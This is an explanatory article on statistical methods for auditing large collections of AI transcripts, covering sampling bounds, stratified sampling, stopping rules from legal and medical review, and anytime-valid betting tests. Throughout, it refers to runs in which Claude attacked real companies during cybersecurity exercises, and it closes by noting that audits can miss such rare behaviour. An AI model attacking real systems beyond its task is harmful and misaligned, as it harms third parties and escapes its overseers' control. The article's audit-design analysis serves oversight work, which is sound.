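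If an auditor reads a random sample of 3,000 from a million unflagged logs and finds none relevant, up to 0.1% of the million, or about 1,000 logs, may still be relevant at 95% confidence. This means that if more than 1,000 relevant logs remained, at least 95% of such samples would contain one. The probability that fewer than 1,000 remain is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on the prior.

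The calculation assumes that the reader recognises every relevant log. If the reader recognises only half, the chance of finding none in the sample becomes (1 − q/2)^n, and the limit doubles to 6/n, or 2,000 logs. In general, the limit is 3/(n × s), where s is the reader's sensitivity, the fraction of relevant logs it recognises. If the same model does the search and reads the sample, it may miss the same kinds of logs both times, bringing s close to zero, so the reader should be a person or a very different detector.

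The rule also applies to a fuzzing campaign whose estimate of missing mass has fallen to zero. If 2,000 inputs have caused no crash and the fuzzer has not changed how it generates them, the chance that the next input causes a crash is at most about 0.15%, with 95% confidence.

### One incident among a million logs

For a lawsuit, a limit of 1,000 may be good enough. If the software found 9,000 relevant documents and at most 1,000 remain, its recall is at least 90%. But if a search has found four incidents, the same clean sample shows only that its recall is at least 0.4%.

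If a million logs contain a single incident, a random sample of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read 950,000. Even to rule out ten or more missed incidents with 95% confidence, the auditor would have to read a random 26% or so of the logs and find none. For the transcripts that Anthropic's first scan set aside, that is about 122 million, 13 times as many as Claude reviewed.

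Sampling works better when the auditor looks for a condition that makes incidents possible and is more common than the incidents themselves. Anthropic's July search missed a whole set of runs with internet access, most of which presumably contained no attack. If such runs made up 1% of the logs set aside, a random sample of 3,000 would contain about 30 of them. The auditor would then know that the search had a gap and could examine every run of that kind.

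Stratified sampling can also help. The auditor divides the logs into groups, or strata, and reads a larger share of the groups where an incident is more likely or would do more harm. Suppose 2,000 of the million unflagged logs come from cybersecurity exercises like those in which Claude attacked real companies. With a budget of 3,000 logs, the auditor could read all 2,000 of these and 1,000 of the rest. The table gives the chance of finding a single missed incident with a reader that recognises it:

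| Where the incident is | Random sample of 3,000 | Stratified sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 2,000 suspect logs | 0.3% | 100% |
| Among the other 998,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

If there is a 10% chance that the incident is among the suspect logs, the stratified sample has about a 10% chance of finding it, more than 30 times that of the simple random sample. However, the limit for the other logs is weaker, rising from about 1,000 to about 3,000. Stratifying doesn't help if an incident is equally likely to be in any log.

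Neither kind of sample can reveal incidents in logs that are missing from the collection. To check for missing logs, an auditor could compare the list of transcripts with an independent record of the runs, such as the bills for computing time. Planted incidents can measure the search's sensitivity with much less work than a sample of discarded logs. If the search finds 60 out of 60, the rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, that it misses at most about 5% of incidents like them.

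### How document reviewers decide to stop

Lawyers usually aim to find a set share of the relevant documents, such as 70%, instead of all of them. Software ranks the documents by likely relevance, reviewers read down the list, and a stopping rule estimates when they have found that share. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) traces this approach to legal work, where one side may have to show statistically that it has disclosed enough.

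Researchers who review medical studies use similar rules. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, tested several on 135 questions about the accuracy of diagnostic tests. They ran each of the first three rules in the table with two settings:

| Rule | When the reviewers stop | Average recall | Average share left unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee | When relevant documents turn up much more slowly than at first | 91% or 100% | 75% or 8% |
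| Target | When they have reached every document in a small random set of relevant ones | 99.9% with either setting | 49% or 33% |
| SCAL | At the point where an estimate of the total, based on samples, implies 70% recall | 98% with either setting | 60% or 56% |
| Perfect knowledge | When recall actually reaches 70% | 75% | 90% |

The last rule is useful only for comparison, since real reviewers do not know the total. The other three led to much more reading than was necessary for 70% recall. The figures are averages, so they do not show how often a single review fell far short.

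Before using the Target rule, reviewers sample documents at random until they find a few relevant ones, then start on the ranked list. If they find T relevant documents by sampling, the chance of reaching all of them in the list before recall reaches 70% is about 0.7^T. That is 34% for three documents and 17% for five, the two settings in the test, and getting below 5% takes nine. Recall in the test was much higher than this suggests, partly because some questions had as few as five relevant documents. When relevant documents are very rare, finding even a few by random sampling means reading a large part of the collection.

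Anthropic made a similar check when it confirmed that its larger search could find the four known incidents. But the Target rule requires a random sample of everything relevant. Anthropic's four incidents were known because earlier searches had found them, so they were probably easier to find than the average incident.

Because recall weights every document equally, Fletcher and Stevenson proposed a different rule, Confidence Boundary, which stops the search when the evidence answers the question. Suppose a doctor would use a test only if it detects at least 75% of cases. Reviewers stop once the 95% confidence interval for the test's detection rate lies entirely above or below 75%. For questions of this kind, searches that used the rule found only 42% of the relevant documents but led to the same decision as the full evidence 93% of the time. An auditor who only needs to know whether a model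 has ever attacked a real company can similarly stop at the first confirmed case, but could not then claim to have found every case.

The decision-theoretic rules that Fletcher and Stevenson tested on patent searches resemble the one-step rule for scanning, except that they use the value of settling the question instead of the loss avoided. A patent application fails if a single earlier document describes the invention, so reviewers stop when they find one or when the next document is no longer worth reading.

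When both kinds of error carried the same penalty, one version of this rule stopped after an average of 3.3 documents per application and led to the correct decision 92% of the time. A competing rule, QBCB, uses stratified sampling to estimate recall and stops when the lower confidence limit passes a target. It stopped after 2,148 documents and always led to the correct decision, but it scored far worse once the researchers subtracted a penalty for each document read. They had set the penalty for a wrong decision at only 500 times the penalty for reading one document. If it were 100,000 times, the penalty for QBCB's extra reading would be about 2% of the penalty for a wrong decision, and the reading would remove an 8% chance of one. The risk of missing a break-in at a real company could easily justify that much reading.

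### Checking until the result looks good

The Confidence Boundary rule recalculates a 95% confidence interval after each relevant document and stops the first time the interval clears the threshold. But an ordinary 95% interval is reliable only if the reviewers decide in advance how many documents to read. If they check it repeatedly and stop once it clears the threshold, each check is another chance for it to clear it by luck.

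Suppose an auditor wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of unflagged logs contain a rule violation. With a sample size fixed beforehand, 299 logs are enough if none contains a violation, 473 if at most one does, 628 if at most two do, and 773 if at most three do. If the true share is exactly 1%, an auditor following any one of these plans will wrongly make the claim about 5% of the time.

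If the auditor plans to read 299 logs but finds one violation, it might extend the search to 473. If it finds a second violation, it extends the search to 628, and if it finds a third, to 773. The chance that it wrongly makes the claim at one of these four points is about 11%. With no limit on reading, it would be certain to reach a point eventually where it could make the false claim.

Redrawing a sample causes the same problem. A team might find a missed incident in its sample, adjust the search and draw a new sample, repeating this until a sample contains no missed incidents. If the adjustments do not help and each sample has a 5% chance of containing none by luck, the team has about a 40% chance of getting such a misleading sample within ten attempts.

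### Betting against a claim

An *anytime-valid* test lets the auditor check the results after every observation and stop at any time. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* builds such tests from bets. The auditor starts with one imaginary dollar and bets against the hypothesis it is trying to reject, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the hypothesis were true. If the dollar grows to $20, the auditor rejects the hypothesis.

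If the hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes a profit on average. An auditor that starts with $1 therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however often it looks. If the chance were higher, the auditor could stop whenever it reached $20 and average more than $1. For an error rate of α, the threshold is 1/α. Statisticians call the running total an e-process.

To show that fewer than 1% of logs contain a violation, the auditor bets against the hypothesis that at least 1% do. Suppose it bets as if the true share were 0.2%. Each randomly drawn clean log multiplies the total by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each violation multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. If the true share were exactly 1%, these gains and losses would balance. With no violations, the total passes $20 after 373 logs, and each violation adds about 200 more:

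| Violations found | Logs needed with a fixed plan | Logs needed with this bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 775 |
| 3 | 773 | 976 |

The bet takes about a quarter more reading than a fixed plan, but it is valid for every row, not just one that the auditor must choose before reading. An auditor could also make the all-or-nothing bet that there are no violations, which is in effect the rule of three. The total would then reach $20 after 299 clean logs, the same number as in the fixed plan, but a single violation would reduce it to zero.

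Anytime-valid tests can save a lot of work when a violation is easy to show. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (González) reports a test of software meant to reveal very little about any one person's data. The test detected violations with a few hundred samples, while earlier methods with a fixed sample size needed 50,000.

### What passing such an audit certifies

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* applies the method to auditors that choose each test based on earlier results. The auditor looks for a group of inputs on which a model's average score is below a set level. In each round, it picks a group it suspects, draws a random input from that group and scores the model's answer.

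The auditor tests two opposing hypotheses. One is that the model has no failing group above a minimum size, and the auditor bets against it from the first round. If the model is supposed to be right at least 90% of the time in every group, the auditor might bet as if it were right only 60% of the time in the group the auditor suspects. A wrong answer then multiplies the auditor's money by 0.4/0.1, or 4, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds. If the auditor starts with $1 and the answers are wrong, right, wrong, right and wrong, the auditor ends up with about $28, and the model has failed the audit.

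The other hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will settle on a failing group within a budget of m tests. If the auditor rejects this hypothesis, the model passes. The auditor starts betting against it only at the mth test, because until then the strategy might still find a failing group. The paper proves that before the mth test, no anytime-valid test can pass a sound model more often than its error rate allows, here 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore fail a model early, but it cannot meaningfully pass one before the mth test.

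The first experiment simulated a model that answered science questions and was worse at chemistry, especially at advanced levels. An auditor that knew where the weakness was could demonstrate it with 15 to 25 answers. An auditor that had to learn where to look needed more answers, but found the weakness much more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan. The best version of the test adjusted its bets to the expected failure rate and split its money among different starting times, so that bad bets made while the auditor was still learning did not ruin the test.

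The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category. Nobody told the auditor which category an item belonged to, but it learned to concentrate on the categories with low agreement. Among the auditors that had to learn where to look, the same version of the test again found failures most often.

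A pass shows only that this auditor's strategy did not lead it to a failing group. In the first experiment, the auditors with fixed plans often passed models that had the simulated weakness. Their verdicts were statistically correct because those strategies would not have found the weakness. The paper shows that a pass becomes evidence about the model as a whole only if the auditor is certain to eventually home in on a failing group whenever one exists, and only as the budget grows without limit.

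The experiments also counted a group as a failure only if it made up at least 5% of all inputs. The seven runs in which Claude attacked real systems made up about one in every 69 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, so a model could pass such an audit and still behave as Claude did in those runs.
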